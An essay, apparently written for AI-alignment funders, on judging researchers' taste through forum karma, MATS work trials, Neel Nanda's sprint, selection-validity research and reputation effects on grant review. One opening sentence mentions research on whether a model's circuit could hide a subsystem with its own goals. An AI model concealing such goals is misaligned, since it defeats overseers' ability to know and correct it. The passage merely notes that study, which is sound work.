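Popular topics have an advantage too. *Forum karma overrates some posts*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how posts about the community gather votes because everyone can follow them and has an opinion. One participant replied that high karma is still a good sign of quality, and that the system mostly errs by giving low scores to good posts that are too technical or that few people saw. If so, a funder can give some credit for a high score but should hardly penalize a low one. Specialists' votes may correct part of the bias. When LessWrong counted only Alignment Forum users' votes in the 2018 review, a technical post on whether the simplest circuit for a task could hide a subsystem with its own goals rose into the top ten overall.

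Some good researchers publish nothing on forums. Their employer may forbid it, or they may fear that their results would help people build dangerous systems. A funder can ask them for a private memo on a problem they considered and rejected, or ask to speak with a colleague who knows their work. Unlike a dated forum post, a memo written for the funder can't prove what the applicant thought at the time, and no commenters have criticized it, so the funder has to find someone to raise objections.

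## Work trials and tests of research taste

Letters, papers and forum posts are all based on earlier work, which applicants often did with help that a funder can't measure. In a work trial, the funder sets the time limit and decides what help applicants may use, and applicants unknown in the field can do as well as anyone else.

The hardest part of designing a trial is deciding who chooses the problem. If everyone works on the same problem, the funder can easily compare their answers but learns nothing about how they choose problems. If applicants choose their own, the funder can judge that choice but has to weigh a partial result on a hard question against a tidy result on an easy one. MATS applicants have taken both kinds of trial.

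| Trial | Length | Who chooses the problem | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste test for many empirical streams | About 90 minutes | MATS | Streams ranked 103 of 393 people |
| Engineering task for one large stream | 5 hours | The stream | 6 offers among 87 people |
| Neel Nanda's research task, then a sprint | About 12 hours, then 2 weeks | The applicant, with suggestions | About 32 people reach the sprint and 8 the fellowship |

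### The MATS taste test

In summer 2026, many of MATS's empirical streams had applicants assess a hypothetical research direction in a two-part exercise called the nanobot scenario. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes the next round's version, which took about an hour and a half and also used a fictional scenario. Its author thought it was meant to test whether people could reason well without being overconfident or giving too much weight to irrelevant information. These skills are part of taste in the wide sense, but applicants used them on a problem that MATS had chosen.

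MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that the test predicted with an AUC of 0.63 (95% interval 0.57 to 0.69) whether any stream ranked an applicant. The main application score predicted this about as well for the same people, with an AUC of 0.62. Graders also sorted the test answers into tiers.

| Tier | People | Average score | Share ranked by a stream |
|---|---|---|---|
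| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 64.4 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 53.2 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 45.9 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 34.6 | 12% |
| Flagged for misusing AI | 24 | 64.2 | 12% |

The gap between 47% and 12% is too large to be chance, but the test separates individual applicants poorly. MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* reports that a quarter of the applicants whom streams ranked scored below 49.9, while the median score among applicants no stream ranked was 50.4.

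Streams could see the results before they ranked anyone, so part of the AUC may reflect their trust in the test. But on a separate writing test for policy and governance work, which 82 people took, the 16 whom streams ranked averaged 3.2, the same as the rest. MATS describes the ranked group's scores as visibly higher, which is inconsistent with its own table.

People who took the optional taste test had stronger applications than those who didn't, with average main scores of 2.68 and 2.25 respectively. MATS thinks this inflates the AUC, but that doesn't follow, because the AUC compares test-takers only with one another. A likelier source of inflation is that the streams that asked for the test were presumably the most inclined to rely on it.

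Among test-takers, taste scores were almost unrelated to the main application score, with a correlation of 0.03. Either the test measures something the rest of the application misses, or its scores are mostly noise. The two parts of the test correlated at 0.64, which makes pure noise unlikely. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the whole test would have a reliability of about 0.78. But both parts used the same scenario, so someone it happened to suit would do well on both. MATS suggests cutting the test to one part to save time. It could instead use the time for a second, unrelated scenario, to see whether the same people do well again.

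MATS could not compare taste scores with performance in the fellowship, the most important comparison, when it wrote its analysis in May 2026, because the fellows had not started. It used a taste test again for the autumn cohort and lists one for the cohort that starts in January 2027, but it doesn't appear to have published how the summer fellows' scores compared with their mentors' ratings. The taste test may not predict performance just because it predicted admission, since the coding test predicted admission better and then showed no positive correlation with ratings.

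MATS should now be able to compare taste scores with mentors' ratings, though imprecisely. About two thirds of the applicants whom streams ranked received offers. If that holds for the test-takers, about 70 of them became fellows, and an observed correlation of 0.3 would have a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.50. Range restriction would probably matter little, because the scores of ranked applicants varied almost as much as those of the others. If taste scores were unrelated to mentors' ratings, MATS could therefore not explain the result by saying it had admitted only high scorers.

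### High scores with a language model's help

The 24 people whom MATS flagged for misusing AI made up 6% of test-takers. They averaged 64.2, almost the same as the top tier's 64.4. If all 24 had gone undetected and been placed in that tier, they would have made up 30% of it.

MATS forbids applicants to use a language model to write any part of an application unless a particular test or form allows it, and it monitors for violations. Streams ranked only three of the 24, although ten were invited to a stream's next step. Their high scores and poor results also lower the test's AUC, which would be roughly 0.66 without them.

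The flagged group contains only the people who were caught. More careful users may be among the 55 in the top tier, so a funder who gives such a test online can't be sure that a high score reflects the applicant's own judgment. Some of those flagged may also have been strong researchers who would have scored well without the models, so the average doesn't show exactly how much the models helped.

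Language models might help applicants a lot on the MATS test, which sets a problem and asks what to investigate next. In the TasteVal benchmark, a model chose experiments on a fixed problem more efficiently than the best human experts. Models did much worse at predicting which proposals experienced researchers would prefer, so a test that required applicants to choose between problems might be harder to pass with a model's help. It might also be harder to grade, since the researchers often disagreed with one another.

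MATS recommends a more explicit policy on AI use. Such a policy could allow AI for everyone, as Nanda does. He recommends language models for coding and writing because he wants to know how well applicants will do with the tools they would really use, but he rejects write-ups that read like careless machine output. This makes sense for judging execution, but it makes problem choice harder to judge, because an applicant can ask a model for twenty questions and pick one. Choosing among them still takes taste, but the funder sees only the one the applicant picked.

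*My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes a 25-minute interview for OpenAI's safety stream, meant mainly to test research taste. The applicant presented a paper they had received the day before, then discussed their research interests. The prepared part went very well, but the applicant was a little unprepared when the interviewer brought up the proposal from the written application. An applicant who had merely accepted an AI model's suggestion for the proposal would probably struggle more at that point.

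### The five-hour engineering task

The largest MATS stream, in which Anthropic and OpenAI share an application with other mentors, used a longer trial with a fixed problem. It reviewed all roughly 600 empirical applicants who had reached the streams and sent about 80 to 112 of them a five-hour research engineering task.

The results of the 87 people who finished were almost unrelated to their main application scores, which varied little after several cuts. Nothing else in the application predicted the results clearly better. MATS found correlations of 0.15 for the commercial coding test, 0.15 for the software engineering grade and −0.17 for the mathematics grade, and all the intervals included zero.

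The stream seems to have relied on the task, since the six people who received offers averaged 31.8 on it, compared with 22.2 for the 80 turned down afterwards. The stream presumably chose people partly for their scores, so this gap doesn't show that the task identifies good researchers. And 29% of those 80 still appeared on some stream's ranking, so a funder shouldn't treat a rejection after such a task as a general verdict on an applicant.

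An engineering task suits this stream because fellows don't need to arrive with a research question. According to MATS, dozens of researchers pitch projects at the start of the programme. Fellows can also pitch their own, and they have about a week to try projects before stating their preferences. The person who pitched a project usually becomes its primary mentor and makes the main decisions. A funder who pays someone to work alone also needs to know whether that person can find a good question, which the task doesn't test.

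That week of trying out projects would make an interesting trial. A funder could give every finalist the same ten pitches and a few days to investigate them, then ask which one they would pursue and why. Because the pitches are the same, the funder could compare the finalists' reasons directly. A coding mistake would also matter much less than in an engineering task. However, finalists would still be limited to problems that somebody else had thought of.

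### Nanda's research task and sprint

Neel Nanda leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has supervised dozens of MATS fellows, and runs his own admissions. His 2025 call, *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, asks applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice. They then submit a write-up and an executive summary, for which they get up to two more hours.

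His ideal application teaches him something new. The applicant states a hypothesis, gathers evidence for and against it, and explains the evidence clearly. His criteria include clear writing, technical skill, truth-seeking, scepticism, pragmatism and good taste, by which he means choosing interesting problems and making good decisions.

About 32 applicants then enter a paid five-week online phase. They spend three weeks part-time on reading, talks and small projects, then two weeks full-time on a research sprint in pairs. The sprint largely determines which eight or so join the 12-week fellowship. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) announced the same structure for the following round, with a December deadline, an online phase in February and March, and the fellowship from June to August.

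This is the only one of the three trials in which applicants choose their problem and the grader judges that choice. It also shows much more of an applicant's work than a 90-minute test does. Applicants have to decide when a result is convincing and when to abandon an idea, and the write-up records some of those decisions.

But the judgment of the problem largely reflects one person's views. Nanda lists many problems he is excited about and says he will be more excited by applications that match his interests, though he also welcomes surprises. His interests have changed, and he is now fairly pessimistic about completely reverse-engineering a model and prefers studying its high-level properties or putting interpretability to practical use. An applicant who picked a good problem in complete reverse-engineering would start at a disadvantage with Nanda but might do well with another mentor.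 A funder running a similar trial could have two people with different research agendas grade each write-up.

The time limit also restricts which problems applicants can sensibly choose. A question must be small to be answered within 12 hours, so applicants who know this will avoid problems that might take a week to set up. Ines, who lost two weeks to a bug in her lie-detector study, could have spent the whole sprint fixing it, while Tomas would have had a clean chart of refusals to show. Nanda would probably have found the chart dull, since he wants to learn something new, but he couldn't have given Ines much credit without a result. When applicants work in pairs, a grader may not know which of them had the idea, as with co-authored papers.

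Nanda reports that all his recent fellows published a paper at a leading machine learning conference as joint first authors. That is a strong record for the programme, but it can't show how well the trial works, because an outcome everyone achieves can't distinguish high scorers from low ones. He also describes his main role as lending fellows his research taste, which includes helping them choose a problem and recognize a dead end, so the papers partly reflect his judgment.

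His admissions process seems to find people whom a CV would miss, but he calls it "still super noisy". In one 2025 cohort, five of the eight fellows had minimal experience of the field, and he says they did very well. Of those who took part only in the online phase, five found other MATS mentors, and Nanda helped eight to ten turn their sprint projects into papers. A useful check would be to follow the people who narrowly missed the final eight. If they later did as well as the fellows just above them, the sprint would not be distinguishing well between candidates near the cut-off.

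### Nanda's trainees and the central screen

Some of Nanda's trainees also went through the main MATS selection for summer 2026, which allows a rough comparison between his method and the central score. MATS traced 23 of them. Streams ranked eight of the 14 who had failed the central screen and five of the nine who had passed.

MATS concludes that the score correctly identified the 14 as below the bar. The bar was a cut-off on that score, so this is true almost by definition and doesn't tell a funder whether the 14 were weaker researchers. Streams ranked 57% of them and 56% of the others, so they don't appear to have been weaker. But with so few people, the real difference could be about 40 percentage points in either direction.

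The rankings are not an independent opinion either. The analysis counts a ranking by any stream, so the eight may include people Nanda chose himself. Other mentors also use his trial. Arthur Conmy, who works for Nanda at Google DeepMind, told applicants he would interview people from the sprint whom Nanda couldn't take. If the sprint impresses mentors for the wrong reasons, both men could have made the same mistake.

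MATS says settling the matter would require Nanda's own ranking of the trainees. The comparison would also need a later outcome, such as ratings by mentors who hadn't seen the sprint, covering both fellows who passed the central screen and fellows who failed it. If those who failed did as well as those who passed, the screen would be rejecting good researchers. If they did worse, a strong sprint would be less informative than it seems.

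### How well work samples predict performance in other jobs

Employers have used work samples for much longer than alignment funders have. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarized 85 years of research on 19 ways of choosing employees. Work samples had the highest correlation with later job performance, at 0.54. The correlation was 0.51 for both intelligence tests and structured interviews, 0.44 for job tryouts, and 0.26 for reference checks.

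Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found lower figures in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*. Their estimate for work samples was 0.33 after correcting for noise in the performance measures; the uncorrected average was 0.26. Structured interviews had the highest estimate, at 0.42, followed by tests of job-specific knowledge at 0.40.

The lower figure for work samples comes from a newer collection of 54 studies. Sackett and colleagues mainly argue that earlier researchers overcorrected for range restriction, but that does not explain the drop, because Schmidt and Hunter's 0.54 did not include such a correction.

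The difference matters to a funder choosing between two applicants. If scores and performance follow bell curves, the formula that converts a correlation into a rate of agreement also gives the chance that the higher scorer will perform better. A correlation of 0.54 gives 68%, and 0.33 gives 61%. These averages also hide differences between workplaces. A follow-up paper, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, recommends that employers consider this variability as well as the average.

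Neither figure transfers easily to research taste. Schmidt and Hunter say that work samples suit only applicants who already know the job, and many newcomers to alignment don't. Most of the studies they reviewed measured performance by supervisors' ratings, and a mentor's rating mostly reflects how well a fellow carried out the work. A 90-minute scenario also covers very little of a year's research, whereas a welding test covers a large part of a welder's daily work.

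Sackett and colleagues do offer some help to a funder who wants to check its own trial. Range restriction is severe when an employer has selected people by the test in question, but mild when it selected them by something else. If c is the correlation between the test and whatever the employer used, and u is the spread of the latter after selection divided by its spread before, their equations reduce to

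remaining spread of test scores = √(1 − c²(1 − u²))

Suppose applicants' written proposal scores correlate at 0.5 with their trial results, and a funder selects the top quarter by proposal score, which halves the spread of those scores. The selected applicants' trial results then keep √(1 − 0.25 × 0.75), or 90%, of the original spread. Selecting by trial results instead would have kept half.

A funder can therefore learn a good deal by giving a new trial to its current grantees, whom it chose by other means, and comparing the results with their past research. All but one of the 54 studies of work samples also tested people who already had the job. The drawback is that experience may improve both the grantees' trial results and their research, which would make the trial seem to work better for newcomers than it does. But the funder gets an answer in weeks, and a trial that can't distinguish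 the funder's best grantees from its weakest is unlikely to do better with newcomers.

### Applicants' time and the limits of a short trial

Applicants put in most of the time these trials take. If each of the 87 people who finished the engineering task took the full five hours, they spent about 435 hours on it, or more than 70 for every offer. At 90 minutes each, the 393 people who took the taste test would have spent about 590 hours on it. People whom MATS turns down do most of this work.

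Tests can still take applicants less time than the alternatives. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes an application that took 35 to 40 hours, including about four for the two tests and 20 to 25 for written answers for nine streams. The author thought three to five streams would have been enough. A trial could save applicants time if it let them skip most of the written answers.

A 12-hour research task is a bigger burden, especially for someone with a full-time job or small children. Nanda also lets applicants spend as long as they like on general learning beforehand, which favors people with more free time. He has tried to make the task worth doing whatever the outcome, and says candidates often learn a lot. The median participant in his online phase rated it 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done, but that rating excludes applicants who didn't get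 that far, and participants received a stipend.

Funders can reduce the unfairness by keeping the first test short and paying for anything longer. MATS does this for its residency, a separate programme, by giving some shortlisted applicants a paid work test. Paying five finalists $50 an hour for a 12-hour trial would cost $3,000, about 7% of the average Long-Term Future Fund grant. The funder would also need time to read the write-ups.

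Money doesn't solve the problem that work trials are short. Someone may choose experiments well during a two-week trial and still spend the following year on a question nobody needs answered.

Funders could grade the choice of problem separately from the trial work. Before the trial starts, each finalist could list five questions they would spend a year on, with a few sentences on who would use each answer and what early result would make the finalist drop the question. Two people could grade the lists without seeing the trial results. The funder would then have five examples of the applicant's problem choice instead of one, and none would have to fit into 12 hours. Applicants can also get such a list from a language model, so the funder would need to discuss at least one question with each applicant in person.

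The longest trial available to most funders is a small first grant. Asya Bergal treated some newcomers' grants at the Long-Term Future Fund as trials. After three months, a funder can see whether the grantee dropped a bad idea, what they replaced it with and how they explain the change. The funder still won't know whether the new question was a good one, but will have seen the grantee choose it without a mentor or a list of questions to pick from.

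## How much being known changes an evaluation

A first grant makes its recipient better known, and the next funder will see it on their CV. The records of MATS and the Long-Term Future Fund can't show how much being known helps, because the best-known applicants may also be the best. Researchers in other fields have separated the effect of reputation from that of quality by showing reviewers the same work under different names, and by comparing people who narrowly won a grant with people who narrowly missed one.

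### One paper under two names

In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) tested reviewers with a finance paper that two of the team had written. Vernon Smith had a Nobel prize in economics and about 54,000 citations, while Sabiou Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. Both worked at the same institute, so affiliation could not favour either. A journal editor invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper, which had not appeared online. Each copy named only Smith, only Inoua or no author.

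Reviewers submitted 534 reports. The main comparison uses the 313 from people whose invitations named no author, so that an author's name could not influence who agreed to review.

| Name on the paper | Reports | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua (novice) | 101 | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Smith (laureate) | 102 | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |

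A randomly chosen reviewer from the Smith group gave a more favorable recommendation than one from the Inoua group about 78% of the time, counting ties as half. That is an AUC of 0.78 for a signal unrelated to quality, since both groups reviewed the same paper. The MATS coding test predicted admission no better than that, even in the cohort where it did best.

Smith's name also raised reviewers' ratings of whether the subject was worth investigating, which is close to a judgment of problem choice. Inoua's name did not clearly lower that rating compared with no name. It did lower ratings of whether the information was new and whether the data supported the conclusions, even though reviewers had the whole paper and could check.

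The name also affected whether researchers were willing to review the paper. Of those who replied, 39% agreed when the invitation named Smith, 31% when it named nobody and 29% when it named Inoua. Reviewers who already knew the paper was Inoua's when they agreed judged it more mildly, and their verdicts were no longer clearly harsher than those of reviewers who saw no name. Newcomers may therefore be judged more fairly by evaluators who chose to look at a newcomer's work.

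The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to alignment funding. Huber and colleagues used a single paper and an extreme contrast, whereas two applicants with short records might differ only in that one has been a MATS fellow. But a 250-word proposal gives a reader much less to check than a finished paper, so the applicant's name could matter more.

Computer science is closer to alignment, though the evidence there is weaker. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* covers 21,535 articles from 71 leading conferences. Newcomers to a conference had a smaller share of its articles if reviewers could see authors' names, even after adjusting for the conference's size, age and reputation. But the study didn't assign review rules at random, and newcomers may prefer to submit where reviewers can't see who they are.

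### Just above and just below a funding line

The Matthew effect, named by the sociologist Robert Merton, is the tendency for recognition to go mostly to those who already have it. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, looked for it in a Dutch programme that gives recent PhDs grants of €250,000. The programme funded everyone who scored above a certain line and nobody below it. Applicants just above and just below the line had nearly identical scores, so luck largely decided which of them won.

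Later, 26% of the narrow winners won a mid-career grant, compared with 10% of the narrow losers. After eight years, the winners had received more than twice as much from later grants as the losers, an average difference of about €180,000. They were also more likely to have become full professors (28% compared with 19%). Yet there was no jump in publications or citations at the funding line to suggest that their research had become stronger than the losers'.

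Part of the gap arose because losers applied less often. Among the narrow winners, 59% applied for the mid-career grant, compared with 40% of the narrow losers, and losers leaving academia or the country did not explain the difference. Bol and colleagues call this part of the effect substantial without giving an exact share, but their percentages allow a rough estimate. Overall, 26% of the winners and 10% of the losers won a mid-career grant, which is 44% and 25% of those who applied. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and still succeeded 25% of the time, about 15% of them would have won, which closes 30% of the gap. If the winners had applied only as often as the losers and still succeeded 44% of the time, about 18% of them would have won, which closes 52%. Applying less often therefore accounts for roughly 30% to 50% of the gap.

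The remainder could mean that the earlier grant impressed reviewers, or that it gave winners time to write better proposals. Later evidence casts some doubt on the first explanation. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with fourteen programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America, and found a much smaller effect. Among applicants near the funding line, 20% of winners and 18% of losers later got further funding. Winners again applied more often, but reviewers don't appear to have scored them any higher. However, most of these programmes had no strict cut-off, and the data followed people only within one funder, so a loser who found money elsewhere counted as unfunded.

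*Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026) compared 408 winners of early-career awards from the UK's Medical Research Council with similar applicants who reached the last stage and lost. The winners brought in more research income afterwards, but overall they did not publish more or receive more citations, though women who won were cited more than women who lost.

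An earlier grant on a CV therefore partly reflects who won a close decision and who kept applying. The first decision may matter more in alignment than in these programmes, because someone whose first application fails may have no salary to support further research, and will then have nothing to show the next funder.

### What reviewers add to a CV

Reviewers do notice more than names and records. Review scores and later results are available for 137,215 research project grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2008. Within the same field and year, grants with scores one standard deviation worse led to about 20% fewer citations. The difference was still about 15% among applicants with similar publications, earlier grants, experience and institutions, so roughly three quarters of what the scores predicted can't be explained by applicants' records. The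 scores predicted exceptional work even better. Grants with scores one standard deviation worse led to 22% fewer papers in the most cited 0.1%.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants that had scored in the best 20%, the range where the NIH now makes most of its choices. Among these, the score was only slightly better than chance at predicting whether a grant would gather more citations than the median (AUC 0.54). Of the grants with the best possible score, 17% led to no citations.

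Both results can be true, and range restriction explains some of the contrast between them. Reviewers can tell a strong proposal from a weak one but can barely rank the strong ones. An alignment funder can rely on careful reading to cut a hundred applications to twenty, but shouldn't give much weight to small differences among the twenty. A familiar name is a tempting tie-breaker at that point, but Fang and colleagues suggest choosing among the top applications at random or according to the funder's priorities.

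The NIH evidence uses citations, which partly reflect how well known an author is, and controlling for institutions and past papers removes only some of that effect. Most of the NIH applicants also had far longer records than a former MATS fellow. Reviewers have less evidence of a newcomer's past work, so more depends on how well they can judge the proposal itself.

### Counting one opinion three times

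Suppose a mentor who admires Tomas's tidy refusal counts recommends him to a fund. The grant pays for six months in a shared office, where he meets two established researchers. He writes a paper with one, and the other agrees to be his referee. The next funder sees an earlier grant, a publication and a referee from a safety organisation. All three go back to one mentor's opinion, though they look like independent reasons to back him. The funder can still learn something by reading the paper, but its existence mostly shows that somebody paid for the time to write it. Ines might have written a better one if she had been given the same six months.

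Bayes' rule shows how expensive this mistake can be. It is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not:

odds after the evidence = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × L₃

Each L is how many times more common a signal is among applicants with good taste than among other applicants, given the signals already counted. If 20% of applicants have good taste, each applicant's odds start at 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Three independent signals that each double the odds raise them to 0.25 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 2, a probability of 67%. If the second and third signals only repeat the first, each multiplies the odds by 1, so the odds rise only to 0.5, a probability of 33%.

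If each grant is $50,000, a funder who made this mistake would expect to spend $75,000 for each researcher with good taste but would actually spend $150,000.

Most cases fall in between. The first fund may have heard the mentor's opinion and also read Tomas's proposal closely. If that reading alone would have multiplied the odds by 1.5, the odds become 0.25 × 2 × 1.5 = 0.75, or a probability of 43%. The next funder can estimate how much is repetition by emailing each referee and earlier funder to ask how they first heard of the applicant and which of the applicant's work they had read before forming a view. People may not remember where an opinion came from, though, and the experiment with false upvotes suggests that readers who see a high score before voting are unlikely to notice its influence.

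### Checks and what they cost

Hiding names is the most direct check, but it can take a lot of staff time. For *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* (Nakamura, Mann and colleagues, 2021), staff removed identifying details from 1,200 NIH applications. Redacting each application took two to eight hours, and checking it took another two to four. At that rate, the almost 100 applications the Long-Term Future Fund received in April 2019 would take 400 to 1,200 hours, though shorter applications would take less. Reviewers still correctly named the applicant or research group in about 22% of the redacted reviews.

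The Beckman Foundation, which supports young researchers in chemistry and the life sciences, had applicants anonymize their own four-page first proposals by leaving out their names and institutions. Reviewers learned who they were only in later rounds. According to *Blinding reduces institutional prestige bias during initial review of applications*, the share of awards going to the 25 most prestigious institutions fell from 75% to 45%. Blinding may not explain the whole drop, because the comparison is between earlier and later years, the pandemic reduced applications in between, and reviewers knew that the foundation was looking for bias. The comparison also doesn't show whether the new winners did better research. Still, staff only had to check that applicants had followed the rules, and reviewers said the proposals were easier to read.

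Anonymity is harder in a small field. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* reports that 89% of surveyed applicants to a New Zealand grant scheme wanted assessors not to know who they were, but some doubted that this was possible with so few researchers in the country. Alignment reviewers will recognise some people by their topic, and might guess that an author they can't place is a newcomer. A funder could still use information about past work by having reviewers score the research question without the name, then read the CV and references and score the application again. The difference between the two scores would show the combined effect of the name and record. The second score might add five minutes per application, or about eight hours for a hundred.

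Asking referees about specific choices, such as which experiment the applicant dropped and whether the referee had suggested it, takes less time because it involves only finalists. Twenty-minute calls with two referees for each of 30 finalists would take 20 hours of the funder's time and 20 hours of the referees' time combined. The calls don't help if no referee has seen the applicant work, so the funder would have to ask that applicant the same questions directly.

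Funders can test their evaluators by recording forecasts. Before a grant starts, each evaluator could write down the probability that two outside researchers, reading the grantee's work a year later without a name on it, will both consider the question worth pursuing. A colleague who has seen only the CV could make the same forecast. If the evaluators' forecasts are no more accurate than the colleague's, reading the proposal has not improved their predictions. With three evaluators and the colleague spending ten minutes each on 30 grants, the forecasts take 20 hours. Grading takes longer, at 120 hours if two people spend two hours each on every grantee's work. Thirty grants give only a rough answer, since an observed correlation of 0.3 between forecasts and later grades would have a 95% interval from about −0.07 to 0.60.

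Forecasts about grantees can't show whether the funder turned away good applicants. *Does the Committee Peer Review Select the Best Applicants for Funding?* (Bornmann, Wallon and Ledin, 2008) examined both funded and rejected applicants to two European programmes for young life scientists. The study used publication and citation data for 668 applicants to one programme (538 rejected) and 297 to the other (258 rejected), so the rejected applicants did not need to fill in a survey.

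Looking up the roughly 75 applicants whom the Long-Term Future Fund rejected in April 2019 would take two working weeks, at an hour per person. But like Sempere's search, this would favour people who publish a lot, which the grantees had money to do. A fairer method is to ask everyone near the funding line what question they now work on and why, then have graders score the answers without knowing who got a grant. Paying people $100 each for 40 replies would cost the funder $4,000, plus the graders' time. With 20 people on each side of the line, the measured difference in success rates could be off by about 30 percentage points in either direction, so the funder would have to combine several rounds.

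Bol and colleagues also suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, so that those who narrowly missed don't give up. This takes only an email, and anyone who applies again will tell the funder what they have worked on since.
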